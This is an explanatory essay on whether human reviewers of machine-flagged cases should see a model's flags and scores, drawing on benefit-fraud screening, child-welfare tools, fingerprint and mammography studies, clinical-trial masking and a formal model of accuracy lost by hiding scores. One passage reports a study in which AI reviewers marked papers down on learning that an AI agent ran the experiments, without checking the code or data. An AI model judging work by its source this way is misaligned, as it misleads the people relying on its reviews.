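# Hiding AI Flags and Scores from Human Reviewers

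## What reviewers of machine-flagged cases can be kept from seeing

Benefit agencies, hospitals, scientific journals and AI companies use models to scan large numbers of cases and pick out a few for a person to judge. Whoever designs the review has to decide whether that person sees all, some or none of the model's output. Hiding output is a form of blinding, the old practice of withholding information that might sway a judgement.

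In Britain, people who claim Universal Credit, a state benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment. In 2024/25 the government provided 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion, and it estimates fraud and error in them at between nothing and £60 million. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) describes a model that estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent. The department keeps the model's specification secret. Requests above a certain threshold go to a member of staff, who looks at all the relevant information and approves or declines them without seeing a risk rating or learning that a model sent the case. The department also mixes in requests from a control group to counter bias among its staff. *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, by the campaign group Foxglove, gives much the same account of how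 caseworkers receive risk-scored claims.

The model in this story is a monitor, which scans cases and picks some for human review. Its probability is a score, the yes-or-no result of applying the threshold is a flag, and the employee is the reviewer. Blind review means withholding the flag, the score or both from the reviewer, either until they have recorded a verdict or permanently.

### What a designer can hide

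The department hides the score and the flag together, but there are more things to hide than these two:

- the flag, so that the reviewer does not know a model picked the case out
- the score behind the flag
- the model's explanation, which may be a written reason or a highlighted passage
- whether a person or a machine made a judgement that the reviewer does see (hiding this is source masking)
- which model produced the material under review, where the material is itself the work of an AI system

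A reviewer who sees a high score can guess that the case was flagged, so hiding the flag means hiding the score too. It is easy, however, to show the flag and hide the score. Boos (2026) proposes this for a journal in *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences*. Three language models would score each manuscript, and the human referees would learn only that it had passed. Only the editor would see the scores, the criticisms and the pass mark. Boos presents this as a safeguard against deference to the machine, but it is a partial one, because every referee would still know that the machine had judged the manuscript favourably.

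A designer can also hide the score from some people and show it to others. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a model scores reports of suspected child maltreatment from 1 to 20. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the staff who screened calls saw the score and, at the top of the range, a "mandatory screen-in" flag that supervisors could override. Neither the investigators who then took up the case nor the courts could see the score. The county hid it from investigators to avoid biasing them, the Associated Press (2017) reported. Investigators also could not easily infer the score from the fact that a case had reached them, because under the first version of the tool, screeners sent on 61 percent of the "mandatory" reports and 31 percent of the low-scoring ones.

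Explanations are harder to withhold, because they are often the reason for having the model. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of applications for SNAP, the American food-assistance programme. It distinguishes risk scores, which rank cases, from pointers to a specific problem inside a case. A score can order the queue without any reviewer seeing it, but a pointer is useful only if someone reads it, and that person then knows that a model found something. In the simulation, reviewers who get a pointer save time by checking that problem without searching the rest of the file, so withholding the pointer would lose that saving.

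Source masking works when the two sources produce material that looks alike. *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China* reports a trial in which senior radiologists received unlabeled findings from either a junior colleague or an AI system and had to guess the source. They guessed right in 26.8 percent of cases, wrong in 24.9 percent, and were unsure in the rest. A bare probability such as 0.87 would be much harder to pass off as a colleague's opinion.

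The identity of the model that produced the material is separate from the monitor's output, so a designer can hide it and show everything else, or the reverse. Knowing it can affect a reviewer's judgment, at least when the reviewer is also a machine. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found that some AI reviewers rated a paper lower, without checking the code or the data, when a statement disclosed that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments. The study did not test human reviewers.

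The flag itself is hard to hide. If a queue holds only flagged cases, reviewers who know how the queue works know that every case in it was flagged, even if the screen doesn't show the flag. This is why the benefits department needs its control group.

### What a flag is worth

How much weight a reviewer should give a flag depends on a few quantities. Suppose a monitor scans 100,000 cases, 199 of which are truly bad, and flags 1,000, including 100 of the bad ones.

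| | Truly bad | Not bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 99 | 98,901 | 99,000 |
| Total | 199 | 99,801 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly bad, here 199 in 100,000, or about 0.2 percent. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that are truly bad, here 100 in 1,000, or 10 percent. Sensitivity is the share of truly bad cases that the monitor catches, here 100 of 199, or about 50 percent. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the 99 bad cases the monitor missed, but it would usually also flag a larger number of harmless cases and so lower the PPV.

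Although its PPV is only 10 percent, the flag has raised the probability that a case is bad about fiftyfold. PPVs of this order are normal when the thing sought is rare. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) covers 1,119,191 women screened in England. Screening found cancer in 0.86 percent of them, and roughly one in five of those recalled for further tests had it.

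With these proportions, the reviewer still has to do most of the work of separating correct flags from false ones. In the example, a reviewer who upholds every flag is wrong 900 times, while one who dismisses every flag is right 90 percent of the time but misses every real case.

### Too much weight and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes the standard definition by Mosier and colleagues, which describes automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The term covers two kinds of error. Upholding one of the 900 false alarms because the system flagged it is a commission error. Overlooking one of the 99 missed cases because the system did not flag it is an omission error, which blinding cannot prevent if reviewers never see unflagged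 cases. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) holds that the bias is most dangerous when people are short of time, the task is demanding and the system seems authoritative, and many review queues meet those conditions.

Anchoring is a narrower effect, in which a number someone has seen pulls their later estimates towards it. A reviewer who would have put a case at 30 percent on their own might see a score of 90, adjust downwards, and stop at 70. Hiding only the score removes that anchor, but the reviewer can still defer to the flag.

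Reviewers do not always anchor on the scores they see. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a field experiment in selective college admissions, where reviewers saw one of two equally defensible scores for an applicant. The experiment found little evidence that their decisions followed the score they were shown. The reviewers may have given the score little weight, or they may have relied on it but ignored modest differences. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, which would call for different designs.

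Algorithm aversion means giving a machine's output less weight than its accuracy warrants. In the worked example, a reviewer who has seen dozens of false alarms may start to treat a flagged case like any other, assuming a 0.2 percent chance that it is a real one instead of 10 percent. Algorithm aversion makes reviewers uphold too few flags, whereas automation bias makes them uphold too many. Hiding the flag can correct either bias, since reviewers can't misweigh a signal they never receive. Hiding it may therefore lead them to uphold more cases or fewer, depending on which bias it corrects.

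Hiding flags and scores also differs from training reviewers to guard against their influence. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) observes that a measure can reduce a bias without making anyone more aware of it. Withholding a score protects the reviewer's judgement on the current case in this way, but it doesn't teach them to resist the score on the next one, when it may be visible.

### Where blinding comes from

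*A brief history of the evolution of methods to control observer biases* (Kaptchuk, 2011) traces masked assessment to exorcism rites of the late sixteenth century. Its best-known early use in medicine came in 1784, when a French royal commission under Benjamin Franklin examined Anton Mesmer's "animal magnetism". The commissioners blindfolded people and told them, sometimes falsely, that they were receiving the treatment. The subjects felt its effects only when told it was happening.

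In modern clinical trials, the closest counterpart to the reviewer is the outcome assessor, who decides whether a patient had the outcome being measured. Assessors can often be masked even when patients cannot. In *Clinical efficacy, safety evaluation, and mechanism of acetylcysteine*, a tuberculosis trial, patients knew whether they were inhaling or swallowing the drug, but the radiologists who read their scans did not. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guideline for reporting randomised trials, describes masking as most important for subjective outcomes and unlikely to matter for outcomes such as death from any cause. In *The impact of blinding on trial results*, Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) pooled earlier comparisons and concluded that trials with unmasked assessors probably overstate the benefits of treatment, though the effect of masking is modest.

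Journals came to the idea separately. *The changing forms and expectations of peer review* credits the *American Sociological Review*, which in the 1950s began to require a detachable cover page so that referees would judge the content and not the author's reputation. Referees can now often identify the author with a web search. Some forensic laboratories withhold some details of a case, such as a suspect's confession, until examiners have compared the evidence. *Blinding as a Solution to Bias* (Robertson and Kesselheim, 2016) covers the medical, forensic and legal uses together. In that volume, *Why Blinding?* (Robertson, 2016) explains the common mechanism as a division of information: different people in a system hold different parts, and the system as a whole still does its job. Allegheny County divides information this way between screeners and investigators.

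Hiding information from reviewers is meant to keep their judgement independent, because a second opinion that copies the first adds nothing, however expert the reviewer. In a Dutch breast screening programme, *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* found that a blinded second reader raised cancer detection from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 screens, but also raised the recall rate from 3.0 to 3.6 percent.

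Cooper and colleagues compared second readers who could see the first reader's opinion with those who could not. In blind mode, the English software showed only the word "Entered" in place of that opinion. Among women at their first screen whom the first reader had recommended for recall, the second reader agreed 74.7 percent of the time when not blinded and 69.8 percent when blinded. Positive predictive value was 20.6 percent without blinding and 22.1 percent with it, with no clear difference in cancers found. Part of the gap probably reflects differences between screening centres, because first readers, who had no earlier opinion to see, also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded.

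### The objection that a score is information

A masked assessor in a drug trial loses little useful information, because knowing who got the drug would only bring in the answer that the trial is meant to find. A monitoring model, by contrast, computes its score from the case, so if the model is reasonably accurate, the score is evidence about the case, and hiding it leaves the reviewer with less evidence. In the worked example, a reviewer who doesn't know the case was flagged starts from odds of about one in 500 when one in ten would be right.

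Allegheny County built its tool because staff working without a score were misjudging cases. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* reports that staff had been screening out 27 percent of the highest-risk cases and screening in 48 percent of the lowest-risk ones. The model itself assigned those risk levels, so the comparison would be circular without other evidence, but nine in ten of the highest-risk children whom staff had screened out were the subject of another report within two years. A Stanford University evaluation then found that, with the score in use, a larger share of the children screened in went on to need further intervention. The investigators who opened those cases never saw the score, so it could not have directly influenced their findings. The evaluation was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised trial, but it does support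 showing a score to at least some staff.

Whether the information helps depends heavily on how often it is right. In an experiment on computer alerts for prescribing, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found that correct advice cut errors by 58.8 percent and incorrect advice raised them by 86.6 percent. The effect may also depend on who receives the information. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) found that second readers in a Scottish service agreed more with first readers who were more experienced than themselves. The study found no harm to the service's results and suggests that newly qualified readers might learn from seeing the earlier opinion.

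An independent verdict is not necessarily a good one. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), two people reviewed the same 60 AI-generated video advertisements without seeing the AI judges' findings. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.17 on faults in how the product appeared and close to zero on scripts and captions. With agreement that low, the verdict on an advertisement depends largely on which of the two reviews it, though two reviewers are a very small sample.

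## Finding out how far a visible machine verdict moves reviewers

Hiding a flag or score can help only if seeing it changes what reviewers decide, so the first step is to measure that change. The basic test is to give reviewers the same cases with the machine's output randomly altered or withheld, then compare their errors. Randomization spreads easy and hard cases evenly across the conditions, so a sizeable difference in errors most likely comes from the output.

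In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. One group worked alone. A second saw recommendations from a model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw recommendations from a model that used both and strongly favoured men. The third group followed its model's advice as readily as the second did, even though the researchers had warned its members that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

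A full version of the test measures reviewers' error rates under three conditions: with the output hidden, with correct output shown, and with wrong output shown. The hidden-output rate is the baseline for measuring how much correct output helps and how much wrong output harms. The help may be close to zero if reviewers discount AI flags. A study that shows output on every case can only measure the harm and the help added together, and several of the best-known studies have this limitation.

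### Order and score in fingerprint searches

When police find a fingerprint at a crime scene, an automated system can search a database and list the most similar prints from best match to worst, each with a similarity score. An examiner then compares each candidate with the crime-scene print and reports an identification, an exclusion or an inconclusive result. *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011) describes three experiments on how the order and the scores affect examiners. The first, which varied only the order, also appeared in a journal as *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (Dror, Wertheim and colleagues, 2012).

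The 23 examiners were all qualified to testify in court, and they made the comparisons as part of their normal casework without knowing about the study. The researchers took 160 marks of medium or low quality and built candidate lists of 10 or 20 prints. They put the true match at the top of the list, near the top, near the bottom or at the bottom, or left it out. The position of a given match varied between examiners. The study included 3,680 lists and 55,200 comparisons, of which 1,832 involved a true match.

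Examiners missed 27 percent of the true matches, and a match's position made little difference overall. They missed 26.2 percent at the top, 28.3 percent near the top, 31.3 percent near the bottom and 26.3 percent at the bottom, differences that chance could explain. But they spent longer on the same print when it came first, and when they compared prints quickly, they were more likely to miss a match lower down than one at the top. The journal abstract reports an effect of position on misses without limiting it to quick comparisons. Examiners chose their own pace, so quick comparisons may have differed from slow ones in other ways.

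False identifications, which can put an innocent person in prison, were rare (49 in 55,200) and clustered in the first two places on the list. This may be partly because the wrong prints near the top looked more like the mark, since they were presumably the best look-alikes in the database. Dror and Wertheim reject similarity as the explanation because examiners sometimes picked a wrong print near the top when the true match was further down the same list. In the 20-print lists, all four false identifications made when the true match was present were of prints above it. But four errors are not many, and they disappear when the researchers exclude probable mouse slips, which leaves 12 false identifications in the whole experiment.

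In the second and third experiments, the researchers altered the scores. In some lists they stretched the range, so that high scores looked higher and low ones lower. This had no significant overall effect on misses in either experiment. In the second experiment they also shuffled some lists, so that rank and score were unrelated to the print, and examiners then missed more true matches. But the shuffling changed rank and score together, and the average score beside a true match fell from about 2,900 to about 1,500. In the third experiment, neither shuffling nor position had an overall effect on misses. Position also no longer affected the time examiners took, but they spent longer on prints with higher scores.

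Dror and Wertheim conclude that rank influences examiners more than scores do. The evidence for an effect of rank is uneven, and scores had some influence too, but the results are a good reason to do more than hide the score. Examiners can still see from a ranked list which print the machine ranked as the best match, and reviewers can roughly infer each case's score from its place in a queue sorted by score. Shuffling would remove that information. People tend to prefer the first option even in a random order, but in a shuffled list that preference would no longer favour the machine's top candidate. Dror and Wertheim say shuffling would be simple to do, but they don't go as far as recommending it, because no condition in their experiments withheld the ranking, and the ranking may help examiners more than it misleads them.

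### Wrong suggestions on scans

The best-known test with deliberately wrong suggestions comes from breast imaging. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying findings on breast images. The readers believed that the suggested grades came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that readers graded correctly:

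| Readers | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced readers did much better than the others but still got more than half of the cases wrong. The gaps between accuracy with correct and with wrong suggestions are large, but they combine the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, because every mammogram came with a suggestion. For example, if inexperienced readers would have graded only half of these images correctly on their own, about 30 points of their 60-point gap would be help from correct suggestions. The researchers also set the error rate at 30 percent themselves, so it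 doesn't show how often a working product errs.

A later study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, separates the two effects better. Nine readers assessed 20 cases both with and without AI. In cases where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 63 percent of readings without AI and 23 percent with it. That 40-point drop directly measures the harm from a false flag. The figure fell from 60 to 47 percent among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63 percent among very experienced readers.

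Both studies found that experience protects readers, but they differ on whether it protects them completely. The aneurysm study had only 30 such readings at each level of experience, so it could easily have missed a modest effect among the very experienced. A manager can reasonably expect senior reviewers to defer less, but shouldn't assume they won't defer at all.

Neither study shows that AI makes readers worse on balance. In *Impact of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening with mammography*, radiologists' average AUC, the chance that a reader rates a random cancer case as more suspicious than a random healthy one, rose from 0.739 without AI support to 0.773 with it. Agreement also rose, from 0.51 to 0.61 among junior readers and from 0.54 to 0.61 among senior readers, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Higher agreement alone would be weak evidence of improvement, since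 readers who all copy the same machine also agree with each other.

### Checking figures and choosing candidates

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested a more clerical kind of review. They had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports, though the researchers had written the figures themselves. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a proposed figure, and judged whether the figure was right. The first three figures were all correct or all wrong, depending on the worker's group, and four of the remaining seven were wrong. The researchers scored only those seven, measuring undercorrection (the share of wrong figures that workers accepted) and overcorrection (the share of correct figures that they rejected).

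Starting with three wrong figures did not make people noticeably more careful, and a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants did not help either. When people had to correct any figure they rejected, they rejected fewer wrong figures but also fewer correct ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed (68 percent with the requirement and 66 percent without it). People with a favourable view of AI accepted more wrong figures, and sceptics were more accurate overall. The researchers had measured these attitudes a week earlier, but for fewer than half of the participants.

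Some of the results suggest that people accepted errors because they were hard to detect, rather than because of automation bias. People caught 82 percent of errors such as swapped digits and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of errors that required an understanding of the accounting rules to spot. In one table, 79 percent of people rejected the proposed figure rather than defer to it. The figure was correct but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction. Everyone saw a proposed figure, so the experiment can't show how many of these mistakes people would have made unaided.

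*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) included a condition without AI. In its résumé-screening experiment, 528 people worked through 1,526 usable scenarios, choosing three of five candidates to interview in each. Four of the five were about equally qualified, two of them White and two from one other racial group. The fifth was clearly unsuitable and served as an attention check. The scenarios had either no AI recommendations or simulated ones that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased.

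Without AI, people chose mostly White candidates for high-status jobs 49 percent of the time. This rose to 90 percent when the system recommended only White candidates and fell to 9 percent when it recommended only non-White candidates. When the system was moderately biased, people's rate of preference was 75 percent, close to the system's 74 percent. Even people who called the system's recommendations poor were 44.6 percent less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when it recommended only non-White candidates.

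These shifts are about as large as such an experiment can produce, partly because of its design. The candidates were equally qualified, so there was no right answer and participants could see no downside to following the machine. Dror and Wertheim point out that a bias changes a verdict only when it pushes the reviewer across the line between two decisions, which happens most easily in close cases. A reviewer with clear evidence of fraud on the screen would probably be harder to sway. Participants also had only four minutes per scenario, and most had little or no hiring experience. The scenario without AI always came first, so practice or fatigue could account for a small part of the difference.

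*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which four people received the same AI-written critique, without a score, of a paper that a machine-learning conference had rejected. They rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6 out of 10, whereas the original referees had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Wang, Spinde and colleagues suggest that the shared critique may have anchored the ratings near the borderline. That is plausible, but the test can establish little without a comparison group. The new raters were different people, two of them never opened the paper, and the original ratings date from after the rebuttal, which the new raters did not have. A second group of four, rating the same paper without the critique, would have made the comparison much more informative, though one paper would still be too few.

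### Masked and unmasked assessors in clinical trials

Medicine has much more evidence on whether masking changes verdicts in general, and two of its main results appear to conflict. In *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012) collected 21 trials in which both masked and unmasked assessors had judged the same outcome, nearly always on the same patients. Most of the outcomes called for judgement, such as whether a wound had healed. For each trial, they used each set of assessments to calculate the treatment's odds ratio, the odds of failure with the treatment divided by the odds without it. On average, the unmasked assessors' odds ratio was 0.64 times the masked assessors' (95 percent confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), so the unmasked assessors exaggerated the benefit by 36 percent.

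The bias arose because unmasked assessors were more lenient than masked ones with both groups, and especially with patients they knew had received the new treatment. They recorded 35 percent fewer failures than masked assessors among treated patients, but only 18 percent fewer among controls. Yet the two sets of assessors agreed on a median of 78 percent of patients, and in the typical trial, reclassifying 3 percent of patients would have removed the bias. An organisation that checks only how often its reviewers agree could miss a bias like this, because it depends on the direction of their disagreements.

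Eight years later, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) reported on the MetaBLIND study, which compared trials that used masking with trials that did not. The study found no evidence of an average difference in estimated treatment effects, whether the people masked were patients, clinicians or outcome assessors. For trials not reported as double-blind against those that were, the ratio of odds ratios was 1.02 (interval 0.90 to 1.13).

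The two studies can both be right because they make different comparisons. Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared two assessments of the same patients, so little other than the masking could differ. MetaBLIND compared different trials, which also differ in their treatments, patients and how carefully researchers ran them, and these differences can hide an effect of masking or create a false one. Pitre and colleagues pooled studies of both kinds and found a ratio of 0.86 for comparisons within trials and 0.82 for comparisons between trials. The one study that adjusted a between-trial comparison for other features of the trials gave 1.04, though Pitre and colleagues rate the certainty of that figure as very low.

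The kind of outcome also matters. Masking hardly affects outcomes such as deaths, so including them dilutes any average effect. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a review of earlier studies, found a ratio of 1.01 in studies that mixed objective and subjective outcomes. For subjective outcomes alone, it found that unmasked assessment exaggerated benefits, whether the outcome was a yes-or-no result, a measurement on a scale or the time until an event.

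An average near zero can also hide large biases in opposite directions. Among the 21 paired trials the ratio ranged from 0.02 to 14.4, so in some the unmasked assessors were far harsher on the treatment than the masked ones. Part of that range is noise from small trials. Researchers may also be more likely to arrange double assessment where they already suspect bias, so the paired trials may overstate the typical bias. Moustgaard and colleagues acknowledge that masking may matter less than people believe, or that confounding and imprecision may have hidden its effect. They advise keeping it in the meantime.

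The paired evidence is more relevant to someone running a review queue, because most flagged cases call for judgement and the organisation can run the same kind of comparison itself. Comparing an office that hides scores with one that shows them would have the same weakness as MetaBLIND. The comparison of English breast-screening centres with and without blinded second readers also had this weakness.

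### Running the test in one's own queue

A live queue in which one flagged case in ten is truly bad, as in the earlier example, already contains both wrong and correct flags, so a test doesn't need fake ones. The software can hide the flag and score on a random half of the flagged cases and show them on the other half. Among the harmless cases, the difference in uphold rates between the halves shows how often a wrong flag leads reviewers to uphold a case they would otherwise have dismissed. Among the bad cases, it shows how often a correct flag prevents a miss. The queue also needs some unflagged cases, because otherwise reviewers could infer that every case without a visible flag had been flagged.

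This design can't show what happens when the monitor wrongly gives a bad case a low score. To test that, the organisation can plant closed cases whose answers it already knows and attach false low scores to some of them. Doing this to live cases could let a real fraud or cancer through.

| Case | What half the reviewers see | What the other half see | Error to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, flagged | The wrong flag | No flag | Upholding a false alarm |
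| Truly bad, flagged | The correct flag | No flag | Missing a bad case |
| Truly bad, planted | A false low score | No score | Missing a bad case |

The fingerprint experiments are a reason to vary a case's place in the queue separately from its score. If the monitor also supplies an explanation, its effect should be tested separately, since reviewers may ignore a score and still follow a highlighted passage. Each reviewer should work under every condition, so that a strict reviewer does not make one condition look stricter. Different reviewers should see the same planted case under different conditions, as the fingerprint examiners did.

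The number of judgements depends on the size of the shift worth detecting. Suppose the error rate is p₁ with the output hidden and p₂ with it on show. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each condition needs about

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

judgements. Judgements by the same person tend to resemble each other, so the true requirement is somewhat higher. Beck and colleagues multiplied by 1.25 when they planned their experiment, and the last column below does the same.

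| Error rate, hidden | Error rate, on show | Judgements per condition | With the allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | about 80 | about 100 |
| 20% | 30% | about 290 | about 360 |
| 20% | 25% | about 1,090 | about 1,360 |

These numbers include only judgements on the relevant kind of case. To detect a rise from 20 to 30 percent in the share of false alarms that reviewers uphold, the test needs about 720 harmless cases over the two conditions. At a PPV of 10 percent, that takes about 800 flagged cases. The same test for misses needs 720 bad cases, which takes about 7,200 flagged ones. A small organisation will have to plant known bad cases to measure misses. It should do so sparingly. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that radiologists may unconsciously shift their threshold when a reading list contains more cancers than usual. If every condition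 has the same mix of cases, the comparison between them is still fair, but the error rates may differ from those in the normal queue.

The right answers must come from a source other than the reviewers' own verdicts, such as a later outcome or an expert panel that sees neither the flag nor the first verdict. If the people who decide the right answers have seen the flag, they may share the bias that the test is meant to detect. Statisticians call this incorporation bias, and it would make reviewers who defer to the machine look more accurate than they are.

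Review times are worth recording, because in the first fingerprint experiment position changed how long examiners spent but had no clear overall effect on their misses. Results should also be broken down by experience, since an average across all staff could hide a large effect among newcomers. With about 360 judgements per condition, finding no difference makes a ten-point shift unlikely, but the test could easily miss a five-point shift. In the worked example, a five-point shift would mean that reviewers upheld 45 more false alarms for every 1,000 flags.

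## Weighing the accuracy lost when the score is hidden

Evidence that reviewers change their verdicts when they see the score is not enough reason to hide it, because many of the changes may be corrections. In the prescribing experiment described earlier, incorrect advice increased errors about 1.5 times as much as correct advice reduced them. If people working alone err equally often in cases where the advice is correct and cases where it is incorrect, showing the advice reduces errors overall whenever it is correct more than about 60 percent of the time.

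The best argument against hiding scores is that reviewers can treat them as probabilities and weigh them along with everything else they know. Suppose a monitor's flags are right one time in ten. If reviewers treat each flag as advice to uphold the case, that advice is wrong nine times in ten, but the same flag is accurate if they read it as a 10 percent chance that the case is bad.

### What a score is worth in theory

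*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) gives a way to calculate the accuracy lost by hiding a score. Each case in the model has a true answer, yes or no, and an AI gives a probability x that the answer is yes. The probabilities have to be calibrated, which means that the true answer is yes in 70 percent of the cases scored 0.7.

V(x) is the chance that a person decides correctly when they know the AI's probability is x. A designer can measure it by showing people scores and counting how often they are right at each score. The designer doesn't need to know why people respond as they do, because V already includes the effects of distrusting the AI or making less effort.

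Reviewers who can't see the score still know, or can learn, how often the answer is yes across the cases they receive. In the model, hiding the scores therefore amounts to replacing each one with the average score:

accuracy lost by hiding = average of V(x) − V(average x)

Whether this is positive depends on the shape of V. If V is convex, its curve never rises above a straight line between two of its points. Merging equal numbers of cases scored 0.1 and 0.9 moves accuracy from the middle of such a line to the curve at 0.5, which is no higher and usually lower. No merger of this kind can raise accuracy, so showing every score is the best policy.

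Suppose an AI gives only three scores, and people who see them perform as follows.

| Score | Share of cases | Person correct when they see the score | AI correct alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40% | 86% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 72% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 40% | 86% | 90% |

If people see the scores, they decide 83.2 percent of cases correctly (0.8 × 86 + 0.2 × 72). If they don't, they know only that the average score is 0.5, and the model predicts they will be right 72 percent of the time. Hiding the scores lowers accuracy by 11.2 percentage points.

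The designer can raise accuracy further by letting the AI decide some cases. An AI that picks the more likely answer is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Where V(x) is lower than that, people are less accurate than the AI, so automating the decision raises accuracy. In the example, this applies to scores of 0.1 and 0.9. Automating those cases and leaving the rest to people gives 86.4 percent accuracy, compared with 82 percent if the AI decides everything. Hiding the score then doesn't reduce accuracy, because every case that reaches a person has the same score.

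An ideally rational reviewer who sees the score would never do worse than the score alone, or worse than they would have done without seeing it. Accuracy is therefore a reason to hide scores or automate decisions only if real reviewers fall short of this ideal.

Reviewers might be less accurate than assumed if they relax when the AI seems sure. If the people in the example were right only 68 percent of the time at scores of 0.1 and 0.9, V would no longer be convex, and accuracy would be 68.8 percent with the scores shown and 72 percent with them hidden. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which people put in less effort when the AI's signal was more precise, and so did worse overall. It may then be best to hide only some of the scores. If a strong score makes people stop looking, the designer might hide the extremes, while with a differently shaped curve it could be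 better to hide the middle. But automating the extreme cases would still give 86.4 percent accuracy in this example, so hiding scores is more useful where a person has to make every decision.

### The assumption behind the calculation

All this assumes that what a person is shown affects their accuracy only through the probability it conveys, so the wording must make no difference. A score of 0.5 must also have the same effect whether the AI scored that case 0.5 or the 0.5 is an average over many cases scored 0.1 and 0.9.

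The second requirement often fails, because cases that are easy for an AI may also be easy for people, even when the score is hidden. People in the example would then get more than 72 percent right without the scores, and hiding them would lower accuracy by less than 11.2 points. At the extreme, if the reviewer's evidence always supported exactly the same conclusion as the model's, hiding the score would not lower accuracy at all.

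The calculation also counts all errors equally, which doesn't suit a search for rare cases. In the earlier queue of 1,000 flags, 100 were correct. A reviewer who catches 80 of those bad cases and wrongly upholds 90 harmless ones is right 89 percent of the time, while one who dismisses every flag is right 90 percent of the time. A designer who cared only about accuracy would therefore dismiss every flag and miss all 100 bad cases.

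The comparison changes if missing one bad case counts as much as 20 false alarms. The reviewer's errors are then equivalent to 490 false alarms, compared with 2,000 for dismissing every flag and 900 for upholding every one. Agarwal and colleagues allow for goals other than accuracy, as long as the result still depends only on the probability. A designer of a fraud or cancer queue should use weighted error totals like these in place of V.

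### A test with five policies

Agarwal and colleagues tested their method on fact-checking by recruiting American adults online to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Of the statements, 65.4 percent were true. The scores came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model at the time of the 2024 experiment, working without internet access. Participants could search the web, earned a bonus for each correct answer and saw the right answer after each statement. The researchers explained that the scores were calibrated and checked that participants understood this.

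In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the score. They were right 73.5 percent of the time, almost the same as the AI alone at 73.3 percent. But at a score of 0.5, where the AI could only guess, they were right 62 percent of the time. At scores below 0.33 or above 0.69, they would have done better to follow the AI. The estimated curve was roughly convex, which implied that people should see the score on any statement left to them.

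The researchers used this curve to predict the accuracy of five policies, then tested all five in a second stage. Each participant judged eight statements under each policy.

| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | The exact score | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything | The average score for one of three bands | 73.2% | 72.5% |
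| People decide everything | Only the overall share of true statements | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| AI decides confident cases | The exact score on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases | Only the average score of the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |

When people decided everything, hiding the score lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points. This is a substantial loss, since calling every statement true would already score 65.4 percent. It is only slightly more than half the 6.2-point loss predicted from the first stage, probably because the statements on which the AI was confident were slightly easier for people too. A designer who estimates the loss only from reviewers who can see the score may therefore overestimate it, and should also test some reviewers who cannot see the score.

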